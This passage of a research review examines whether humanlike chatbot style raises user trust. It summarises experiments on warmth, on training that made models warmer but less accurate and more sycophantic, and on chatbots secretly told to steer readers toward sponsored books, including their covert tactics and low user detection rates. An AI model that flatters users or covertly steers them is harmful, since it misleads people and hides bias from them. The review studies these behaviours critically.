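*Believing Anthropomorphism* also found that people who saw the system as more humanlike rated it as more trustworthy, but the questionnaire on human-likeness included a scale from "incompetent" to "competent". Part of the correlation is therefore built into the measure. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separate the attribution of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from that of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning.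 Crediting a chatbot with intelligence may be a fair assessment of its ability, whereas crediting it with feelings is closer to what critics of humanlike design have in mind. (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, have since used the same two cues to compare four generations.)

Finance is a natural place to study over-trust because bad advice there costs money. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, randomly assigned 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, to one of eight versions of a financial chatbot. Each version had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a bot number, and either a friendly manner with small talk or a detached, procedural one. Participants followed prompts to ask how to invest their savings and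 received a recommendation. They then used seven-point scales to rate the chatbot's human-likeness, their trust in it and the risk of following its advice.

Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing trust. Their data give the view less support than this suggests. The eight versions of the chatbot produced no reliable differences in trust, whether trust meant confidence in the chatbot's competence (p = 0.60) or an emotional bond with it (p = 0.28). The design did change how humanlike the chatbot seemed, but it explained only 1.6% of the variation in those ratings. Users rated the fully humanlike version 0.57 points more humanlike than the fully machine-like one. The friendly manner accounted for most of this difference, the photograph added a little, and the name David had no effect.

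The conclusion about risk depends instead on differences between people in how humanlike they found the chatbot. Those who found it more humanlike had more confidence in its competence, and those with more such confidence saw less risk in following the advice. Yet people who found it more humanlike saw slightly *more* risk overall. The regression coefficients show how both can be true:

overall association = direct association + association through trust

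0.084 = 0.154 + 0.218 × (−0.320)

People who rated the chatbot one point more human-like trusted its competence 0.218 points more on average, and each point of that trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplied together, these figures give a 0.07-point reduction in perceived risk. But among people who trusted the chatbot's competence equally, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk, which more than offsets the reduction.

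The effect of the design itself would be smaller still. Even if every link in this chain is causal, switching from the fully machine-like version to the fully humanlike one would lower perceived risk through trust by only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. And the links may not be causal, since people who liked the chatbot may have rated it highly on both human-likeness and trust. Reani and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that trust reduces perceived risk.

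The study focuses on perceived human-likeness on the grounds that two people can see the same interface and experience it very differently. That is reasonable, because an average over all participants could hide a strong effect on a few. People who know little about finance may be most at risk. Among them, the reduction in perceived risk through trust was larger (0.093 points, compared with 0.060 among knowledgeable participants), and the opposing direct association was too weak to distinguish from zero.

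The experiment therefore shows an association between perceived human-likeness and trust, but not that humanlike design raised trust. It cannot show over-trust either. Reani and colleagues did not vary the quality of the advice, so participants who saw little risk in the recommendation may have been right.

Better evidence that warmth raises trust comes from an experiment that varied warmth and competence separately. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people in Los Angeles, with an average age of 21, talk to a chatbot running on Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level, in all nine combinations. Participants had two exchanges with each version and then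 rated it on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Change from minimal to maximal warmth | Change from minimal to maximal competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no reliable change |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |
| Competence | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Closeness to the user | +0.76 | +0.41 |

Warmth raised trust by about a quarter as much as competence did. It also made the chatbot seem more competent when its competence setting stayed the same, which is the kind of halo effect that the view predicts. Warmth seems to have added about as much trust to an incompetent chatbot as to a competent one, since there was no sign that the two settings interacted (p = 0.90). If so, friendliness raises trust whether or not it is deserved, but doesn't change how much more users trust a competent chatbot than an incompetent one.

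Nearly all of the gain in trust came between minimal and medium warmth, and the highest setting added nothing measurable. A company whose chatbot is already moderately friendly may therefore gain little trust by making it friendlier. The result could also mean that people penalise coldness more than they reward warmth. For the other 57 participants, the versions differed in empathy. These participants trusted the chatbot more when it seemed to understand what they were thinking or feeling, but not when it seemed to share their emotions.

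In this experiment, people did trust the chatbot more when its manner was warmer. They plausibly trusted the warm and incompetent version too much, but Kadambi and colleagues did not score the chatbot's answers or observe whether anyone acted on them. The instructions could also have changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so some of the added trust may have been a response to differences in the quality of the advice.

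Outside the laboratory, daily ChatGPT users find it more humanlike and trust it more than people who use it less. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 Americans about searching for information, of whom 113 used both ChatGPT and Google every day and 60 used only Google daily. On a five-point scale, the daily ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT 4.30 for trustworthiness and 3.97 for human-likeness, while the other group rated it 3.47 and 3.03. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they trusted Google.

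Daily ChatGPT users were also more willing to accept errors. They averaged 3.52, just on the side of agreement, when asked whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it feels more human, even if it is sometimes wrong or misleading. The others averaged 2.72. Questions about ease of use and conversational style produced similar gaps, so the difference was not specific to human-likeness.

The survey shows higher trust among certain users, but it does not show that their trust is too high. It used a single question for each attitude, and it does not establish whether human-likeness increases trust, whether trust leads people to use ChatGPT more, or whether frequent use makes ChatGPT seem more human. Willingness to accept errors is also different from over-trust, since a person who knows that a source is sometimes wrong and uses it anyway for convenience may be judging it correctly. Yazan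 and colleagues suggest that daily users of both services check ChatGPT's answers on Google, which would make accepting some errors sensible. Among those who used only Google daily, the most often preferred feature of ChatGPT's design was the absence of ads, but that finding is already dated because free users in the United States began seeing ads in 2026.

A smaller exploratory study, *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. Its 60 participants adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders, described it as more humanlike and reported more trust. But having control over the chatbot may have raised their trust by itself, and again nobody tested whether the trust was deserved. In contrast, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied humanlike design in an experiment covering ten countries and found no general increase in trust.

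### Warmer models give worse answers

If a chatbot's advice gets worse and users don't notice, their trust becomes too high even though it hasn't risen. This is why the most important recent evidence for the view comes from an experiment with no human users.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to "infer positive intent", so a warmer model is one that appears more benevolent. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style. The rewrites added expressions of empathy, informal language, validation and words such as "we". They instructed GPT-4o to preserve the meaning and factual accuracy of every reply, and checked a sample of 50.

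They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller models with public weights on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer. The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the model and the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia, but the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, which most models dismiss but a warmer one may treat as an interesting possibility.

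The damage depended on what the user said. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the questions an extra sentence that expressed a feeling, an attitude to the model or how much was at stake. In half the tests, they also added a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe.

| What accompanied the question | Extra errors from warmth training, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
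| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several analyses, and in one of them the effect for plain questions is 6.8 points. Users have trouble noticing sycophancy because the answer confirms what they already thought. To stay calibrated, a user would have to trust a warm model less after mentioning that they were sad. People probably trust somebody more after being comforted, though this study did not test that.

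Ibrahim and colleagues tried to show that warmth itself caused the extra errors. Further training can make a model worse overall, but the warm versions scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

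The most convincing control used the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. Three models trained on these replies did about as well as before or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The researchers acknowledge that the cold and warm styles may differ in other ways, but the training procedure itself evidently did not cause the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without training, also tended to increase errors, but by less and less consistently.

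Two explanations seem likely. People who want to be kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting others, so a model trained on human conversations may learn kindness and evasion together. Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and raters may reward a warm answer over a correct one. Choosing between model versions by how often users return could have the same effect. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an example from a deployed product, a GPT-4o personality update that OpenAI withdrew over sycophancy.

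It is unclear how far these results apply to today's chatbots. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and large developers use more elaborate training that could reward warmth and accuracy together. Messages that combine sadness with a factual question may also be fairly rare. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. The results are probably most relevant to smaller companies that build companions or advisers by giving an existing model a modest amount of extra training.

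The study shows that warmth can lower quality, but it did not measure trust, so the link to over-trust is a reasonable inference. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its users expect it to be right 80% of the time. If warmth training reduces its accuracy to 73% and users do not notice, they over-trust it by 7 percentage points, even if its warmer manner does not affect their trust. If the manner also raises their expectation to 85%, the gap is 12 points.

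People might notice the decline. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, competence affected trust much more than warmth did, so users respond to obvious differences in quality. But a chatbot instructed to be incompetent is easier to spot than one that makes a few more mistakes per hundred answers, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were poor at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. To test this directly, researchers could give people the original and warm versions of the same model, score the answers, and record which ones people followed. Experiments with sycophantic chatbots come closer to this because they include human users.

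## The view that content matters more than humanlike style

Some researchers accept that people treat chatbots as social partners but doubt that humanlike design causes over-trust. They argue that people decide whether to believe a chatbot mainly from what it tells them, so a name or a cheerful tone affects users' impressions of it more than their behavior. If so, a plain chatbot with a hidden sponsor is about as dangerous as a friendly one, and removing the friendliness would do little to protect users.

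Even if content matters more than humanlike style, people could respond strongly to it and still be poor judges of its quality. "Content" covers an answer's accuracy, but also which arguments it includes and whether it sides with the user.

### Ten countries and no general rise in trust

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran the largest experiments on humanlike design, with 3,500 participants. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as humanlike and 75% as conscious. But when asked to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), the chatbot's grasp of their perspective (24.4%) and its response speed (22.5%). A questionnaire can evidently produce beliefs about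 a chatbot that people would not otherwise have expressed, so studies that correlate such ratings with trust call for caution.

The second experiment had 2,400 participants in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers used answers from the first experiment to build two sets of humanlike features. The design set gave the chatbot a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal wording, and replies that varied in length and speed. The sociability set included warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and a personality that adapted to the user's. Each participant talked to a chatbot with neither set, one set or both.

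Both sets together raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and each alone raised them by about 0.2. But in the trust game, people sent the most humanlike chatbot almost exactly as much money as the least humanlike one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations (d = 0.002). Because a study can miss an effect if it is too small, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size. They ruled out effects of d = 0.2 or more, the conventional threshold for a small effect. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either.

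Engagement did rise (d = 0.25), though the paper describes the measure as the number of messages in its text and as their average length in its figure. The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, which may partly explain why people did too. Still, a company that wants longer conversations could benefit from humanlike design even if the design doesn't increase trust.

The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say that they trusted it. In Japan, all three fell when the chatbot had the design features without the sociability. These are tendencies at best, because each version had only about 100 participants per country and the country analysis made 108 comparisons (six countries, six outcomes and three humanlike versions). About five of those would be significant by chance if the humanlike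 features had no effect.

The main weakness is the trust game, in which the AI was openly selfish and participants had no advice to follow. The AI's stated motive may have outweighed any effect of a friendly manner, and conversations about food gave people little reason to wonder whether the chatbot was right. GPT-4o is also sociable by default, so even the least humanlike version conversed fluently.

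Three of the four researchers work at Google, and the fourth did the work while at Google Research. Their conclusion that governments should avoid blanket restrictions on humanlike design suits a company that sells chatbots. They wrote a plan for the second experiment in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem. However, they have published their data and code, and it is hard to get a result this close to zero by choosing a favourable analysis.

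### A plain chatbot that argued against experts

A chatbot that argues a case resembles one with hidden incentives more closely than a chatbot that chats about food does. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave 407 people in the United Kingdom a story about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other services. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

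Participants then questioned a chatbot running on GPT-5.4, which had hidden instructions to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prepared arguments with everyone and did not tell anyone how to decide. A warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. A tailored version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Afterwards, participants decided again.

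| Version of the chatbot | Fall in confidence in the experts, in points | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The plainest version lowered confidence in the experts most. The difference was statistically reliable compared with the versions that had one added feature, but not compared with the version that had both. Praise and personal references may have made people suspect an attempt to persuade them, or the analogies, which added about 21 words per answer, may have diluted the arguments. The researchers did not test either explanation.

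Reliance, measured here as switching from approving the budget to rejecting it, did not differ detectably between the versions. With about 70 initial approvers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point difference, so it is weaker evidence of no effect than the trust game. It does show that a chatbot can be influential without charm, since more than half of the people who had sided with the experts changed their decision after talking to the plainest version.

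Some of that influence may have had little to do with AI. No comparison group read the same arguments in a leaflet or heard them from a person, and the chatbot's arguments came last. Yazan and colleagues suggest that users defer to an AI more readily than to an expert, but their participants may have found the second set of arguments convincing. The scenario also had no correct answer and no personal consequences, so the switches cannot count as over-reliance.

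The trust ratings are more revealing because they show over-trust without any humanlike style. The scale that the paper calls "competent trust" measured whether participants thought the assistant gave unbiased information, was honest and had integrity. The average was 4.9 out of 7, which leans towards agreement, although the chatbot had been secretly instructed to argue one side. Participants were wrong to think it unbiased, whatever the merits of the budget. The neutral, untailored version received the highest average, 5.1, but the versions did not differ reliably.

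Participants who reported more familiarity with seven AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", rated the chatbot lower on honesty and integrity but were more likely to follow it. They may have overestimated their ability to judge its arguments, or thought the arguments were good while distrusting their source. Familiarity was self-reported, so it could also reflect confidence more than knowledge.

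### Human-likeness and trust across generations

If seeing a chatbot as humanlike made people believe it, the groups that find it most humanlike should believe it most. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) compared 1,485 Americans from four generations. (An earlier abstract by Cohn and colleagues reported 1,530.) The participants came from the experiment in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, in which some people heard a voice read the answers, so the comparison is a new analysis but not independent evidence.

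As expected, Generation Z participants, aged 18 to 26, found the system the least humanlike, trusted it least and gave its answers lower ratings for accuracy. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, did not follow this pattern. They found the system more humanlike than average but rated its answers as less accurate than average. As far as the researchers knew, all the answers were accurate, so the sceptical groups trusted them too little.

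Older participants were also more inclined to check answers about health and medication against other sources, and less inclined to check those about cooking, travel and careers. This is sensible for people who are more likely to take several medicines, and the choice of what to check depends on the question rather than on how human the system seems.

At every age, as in the full sample, hearing the humanlike voice made the same answers seem more accurate, which counts against a strict version of the content view. The word "I" made no overall difference. Cohn and colleagues, most of whom also work at Google, suggest that participants may have stopped noticing the phrase because it opened every answer.

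### Agreement moves people more than tone

The best direct comparison of style and content comes from research on sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by testing eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

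In the first experiment with people in their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 Americans to imagine themselves as the poster in one of four such disputes. Participants read a reply in which an AI told them either that they were in the right or, in line with the forum's verdict, that they were in the wrong. Each reply had a neutral or humanlike style. The researchers produced the humanlike replies by having GPT-4o rewrite the neutral ones with the same content but in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend.

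On seven-point scales, people who read an agreeing reply felt 2.07 points more in the right and were 1.34 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The friendly tone had no significant effect on either judgment, alone or combined with agreement. People also had more trust in the agreeing AI's capability and integrity. If the forum's verdict was right, they trusted the worse advice more.

Tone did affect one rating, but in an unexpected direction. In the neutral style, agreement raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7. In the friendly style, agreement raised it by only about 0.04 points, if the regression used the usual coding, as the published averages suggest. A friendly tone seems to have helped an AI that told people they were wrong earn almost as much trust as one that agreed with them. This result needs repeating, because it is only just distinguishable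 from zero and the preprint and the published paper give slightly different figures. But it suggests that removing warmth could make unwelcome advice even harder to accept.

A second experiment, with 801 people, varied whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more and thought the advice was better, but the source made no significant difference to how much a reply that agreed with them changed their judgment of the dispute.

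In the third study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who talked to the agreeing AI felt 1.03 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends. They also rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher, so choosing chatbot versions by how often users return could favour sycophancy.

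These experiments had no neutral condition, so agreement may have raised trust or criticism may have lowered it. In the live chats, the disagreeing AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Like the agreeing AI, it was not an honest adviser, and some of the people who trusted it less were surely right to do so.

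Similar results come from discussions of public issues. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people debate a topic such as space exploration with GPT-5 for up to five minutes. The model argued for or against, in an extroverted or introverted manner. People found a model that shared their opinion warmer and more trustworthy, competent and persuasive, whereas matching their personality had weak effects or none. Some of the perceived warmth that surveys link to trust in chatbots may therefore come from agreement.

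Agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical user who pays no attention to tone. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of evidence, in which the AI picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis instead of sampling them from the world. Suppose a user thinks a hidden rule is equally likely to allow only even numbers or any whole number, and it actually allows any whole number. A sycophantic assistant gives five examples, all even. If the user assumes that the examples are random, each is twice as probable under the "only even" rule, so the odds in its favour rise to 32 to 1 and the user becomes 97% sure of the wrong rule, even though every example was true. A sponsor's assistant that mentions only the facts in favour of one hotel could work in the same way.

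Yet people do not always trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behaviour with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a test in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the default, but their ratings of the default and the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

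The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. The result could also mean that default chatbots already agree with users often enough to gain most of the goodwill that agreement can bring, since the default version shared the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Participants trusted the objective version less, but it was not clearly less influential. They changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and those who talked to the objective one were more likely to lose confidence in their views than those who talked to the default.

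### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because researchers have used "humanlike" for different features and "trust" for different responses. The table compares the results, starting with Kadambi and colleagues' experiment in Los Angeles, described earlier.

| Experiment and feature | Belief in the AI's competence | Trust ratings | Choices or judgments |
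|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles experiment, warmth | rose | rose | not measured |
| Cohn and colleagues, voice | rose slightly | accuracy rose, overall trust unchanged | not measured |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, design and sociability | unchanged | unchanged overall | money sent unchanged |
| Yazan and colleagues, praise and emojis | not measured | unchanged | decisions unchanged |
| Cheng and colleagues, friendly tone | unchanged | changed only for integrity | unchanged |
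| Cheng and colleagues, agreement | rose | rose | changed strongly |

The evidence that humanlike style raises trust consists of ratings. No experiment in the table found that style alone changed what people chose or how they judged a dispute. This gives limited support to the view that content matters more, because the choices involved a game, an invented city and imagined quarrels. Ratings can also understate influence, since people rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had written it but were still influenced by it.

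Perceived competence explains more of the pattern. When a feature made the chatbot seem more capable, some measure of trust also rose, and when competence ratings didn't change, trust mostly didn't either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues explain their null result this way. A voice may suggest a polished product, and a very cold chatbot may seem to be working badly, whereas a name and some emojis give little indication of ability. But people who like a chatbot may rate it highly on everything, in which case perceived competence would be another effect of trust rather than its cause. The rise in competence ratings with a voice was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for education, race and gender.

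A chatbot's initial warmth also matters, since warmth beyond a medium level added no measurable trust in the Los Angeles experiment. The neutral chatbot in Harborview already scored 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, and GPT-4o is friendly without being told to be. Experiments that add friendliness to an ordinary modern chatbot may therefore find little further gain in trust. They test the effect of extra warmth, but critics of humanlike design also object to the default warmth.

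The financial chatbot discussed earlier gave investment advice, yet its humanlike features produced no reliable change in trust. This result fits poorly with the popular explanation that the effects are missing because the stakes were low. But the money was imaginary, and nobody in these studies stood to lose savings or health by following a humanlike chatbot, so the effect of style when people have something serious to lose is unknown.

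Experimenters can change an answer's tone while holding its content fixed, but developers usually cannot. Warmth training made models more likely to endorse false beliefs, so a product that becomes friendlier may also become more agreeable, and agreement changes users' judgments. Critics of humanlike design could therefore be right about these products even if content affects users more than style does. A developer who found a way to make a model warmer without making it more agreeable could keep the warmth and remove most of the harm.

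### The experiment that would decide

None of these studies independently varied how humanlike the assistant was and whether its advice was honest or steered, which a test of the two views requires. An experimenter could first find out what each participant wants from a hotel or a laptop, so that one option is clearly the best for them. Participants would then spend real money with the help of one of four assistants, plain or humanlike, and either honest or secretly steering them toward a sponsor's worse product. The plain and humanlike versions of each kind of advice would have to use the same arguments.

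The invented figures below show the share of people who would take the recommended product under three hypotheses.

| If humanlike style... | Plain, honest | Plain, steered | Humanlike, honest | Humanlike, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has no effect | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| raises reliance on all advice | 70% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| hides the steering | 70% | 50% | 70% | 60% |

The content view predicts a result close to the first row. The second and third rows would both support the critics. In the second, humanlike style raises reliance on good and bad advice equally, so the gap between them stays at 20 points. In the third, style halves that gap, so people become worse at telling good advice from bad. A study that used only steered advice could not distinguish the second row from the third, and in a study that used only honest advice, the third would look like no effect.

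An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap would require about 2,900 participants making one choice each. That is more than most of these studies had, but only slightly more than Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited for their second experiment. The assistants should include cold, ordinary and very friendly versions, because the effect of added warmth may depend on how warm the assistant already is. Some participants should also use their assistant for several weeks and be free to stop, since humanlike design might cause harm by keeping people with a steered adviser for longer, even if it doesn't make any recommendation more convincing.

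## The view that users cannot detect a hidden sponsor

Humanlike style and persuasive content would matter less if users could tell sponsored advice from honest advice, but some researchers doubt that they can. Search pages show paid results in their own place, so readers can learn to skip them. In a chatbot with a sponsor, the same model answers the question, picks the products and describes them, so a sponsored answer can look just like a helpful one.

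The view combines two claims, that hidden sponsors change what people choose and that people fail to notice. A third claim, that people end up worse off, often accompanies them but needs its own evidence. Most of the evidence for the view comes from three experiments in which people talked to a chatbot with a secret goal.

### Two thousand readers choose a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book afterwards. A fifth of the books they saw, chosen at random, were sponsored.

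One group used an ordinary search page, which showed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that offered five books per request, usually with the sponsored one first. For one of these groups, the chatbot showed the books' catalogue descriptions. For the other three, it wrote its own, under instructions to "strongly nudge the user" toward the sponsored book.

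The three persuasion groups differed in how open the chatbot was. One group had no warning, and another read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on them. For the last group, the instructions also required the model to avoid raising suspicion and to keep its descriptions similar in length. Each participant's chatbot ran on one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2).

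| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book rather than take $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
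| Persuading chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

People choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, and the four-point gap between the search page and the plain chatbot could easily be chance. Persuasion had a large effect. Assuming it pushed nobody away from the sponsored books, it led nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen something else to take one (34.4 of 73.2 points). On the same assumption, the chatbot that hid its intent led about a fifth of them to do so.

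The rate for the persuading chatbot ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 people per model, the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All five models steered people effectively, at least when plainly instructed to.

Salvi and colleagues stress that people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with a persuasive chatbot as with search. This compares persuasive text with neutral text more than it compares chatbots with search engines. The study didn't show the persuasive descriptions on a search page, where they might have sold the sponsored books just as well.

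### Faint praise for the other books

To find out how the models persuaded people, the researchers defined eleven tactics and had three AI models check every book description for them, counting a tactic only when all three found it. The persuading chatbot used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often. It attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often, and gave them flat descriptions 42 points more often. It rarely gave praise that was demonstrably false.

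The researchers then asked which tactics predicted success. For each conversation, they measured how unevenly the chatbot had applied each tactic to sponsored and other books, and fitted this equation:

chance of choosing a sponsored book = baseline for the group and model + sum of (weight of each tactic × unevenness in its use)

Unevenness ranges from 0, when the chatbot treated all books alike, to 1, when, for example, it attached caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one. The weight for caveats was 20.9 percentage points, meaning that a chatbot going from 0 to 1 on caveats would be that much more likely to succeed, with the other tactics unchanged. Flat descriptions had a weight of 18.9 points and links to the reader's tastes 11.8. The remaining eight tactics had no reliable association with success.

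Playing down the other books therefore predicted success best, but this does not show that criticism persuades better than praise. Nearly every conversation praised the sponsored book lavishly, so praise varied too little for the analysis to measure its effect. The models also chose their tactics in response to what people wrote, so readers who were already easy to persuade may have prompted more of them. When the analysis included word counts and measures of tone, all three associations narrowly lost statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

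The tactics still help explain why steering is hard to see. An honest adviser might also warn that a novel starts slowly, and the warning may be true. The bias lies in which books get the warnings, so a reader would need to know all five books to notice it. Checking facts would help little, as in Wu and colleagues' tests, where models steered customers mostly by leaving out information.

### How few people noticed

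After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who had then marked the books that the chatbot or search page seemed to favour. The detection score was the share of marked books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. Someone who marked one sponsored book and one ordinary book scored 50%. Missing sponsored books didn't lower the score, so someone who saw three and marked only one of them, with no wrong guesses, scored 100%.

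The persuading chatbot's score of 17.9% is therefore the share of participants who reported bias (22.3%) multiplied by the share of the books they marked that were sponsored (80.1%). When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% of participants reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they marked were sponsored. Most participants failed because they suspected nothing, but those who suspected bias could usually identify the books being promoted.

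The score may understate what people noticed. In the group with labels, everybody had read a warning, yet 60% reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these participants may have registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that openly promoting a product is not bias. Without labels, a reader who noticed the chatbot heavily praising one book could reasonably have concluded that the book was good.

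However, about 11% of people reported bias when the chatbot merely listed books with their catalogue descriptions, so some of the suspicion in the other groups was probably guesswork. If we treat that chatbot as an honest assistant, we can apply the discrimination measure used by Steyvers and colleagues. Here, it is the chance that a random user of the steered chatbot is more suspicious than a random user of the honest one, with ties counting as half and 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The result is 0.56 for the persuading chatbot, 0.52 for the one that hid its intent, and 0.65 with the warning and labels.

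Real users face a harder task than these participants did, because an honest adviser also has favourites and describes them warmly. No group in this experiment had a chatbot that recommended a book on its merits. The participants could barely tell a sales pitch from a neutral description, so they would probably do worse at telling paid enthusiasm from sincere enthusiasm.

The researchers do not report whether people who noticed the bias were less likely to take a sponsored book, but the totals show the minimum share of the others who took one. Even if everyone who noticed the persuading chatbot's bias chose a sponsored book, half of the people who noticed nothing must have chosen one too, compared with 27% of all users of the plain chatbot. The persuading chatbot therefore had a substantial influence on people who did not notice its bias. For the chatbot that hid its intent, the same assumption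 gives 31%, hardly more than 27%. That chatbot probably influenced many people without their knowledge, but the published figures do not prove it.

Hiding the intent also lowered the share of sponsored choices by about 20 percentage points. The models hid it mostly by treating the other books more evenly. A sponsor who wants more influence may therefore have to accept more visible steering, although most people did not notice even the most visible version.

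The experiment made detection harder by having participants agree not to look up the books elsewhere, whereas a real shopper can read reviews or ask a friend. Participants also had only one short session, and nobody paid them for spotting a sponsor. The experiment therefore shows that most people did not detect steering when they had little reason or opportunity to look for it, but it does not show that users cannot detect it.

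### Influence is clearer than harm

All the books came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, and the sponsored ones were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others. Someone the chatbot persuaded to switch from one well-liked novel to another may have lost very little.

The researchers let people swap their chosen book for $1 to measure how much they valued it. Users of the persuading chatbot kept their books at least as often as users of the plain one. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.8 percentage points less often to 16.5 points more often, which rules out a large fall. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models generated genuine conviction.

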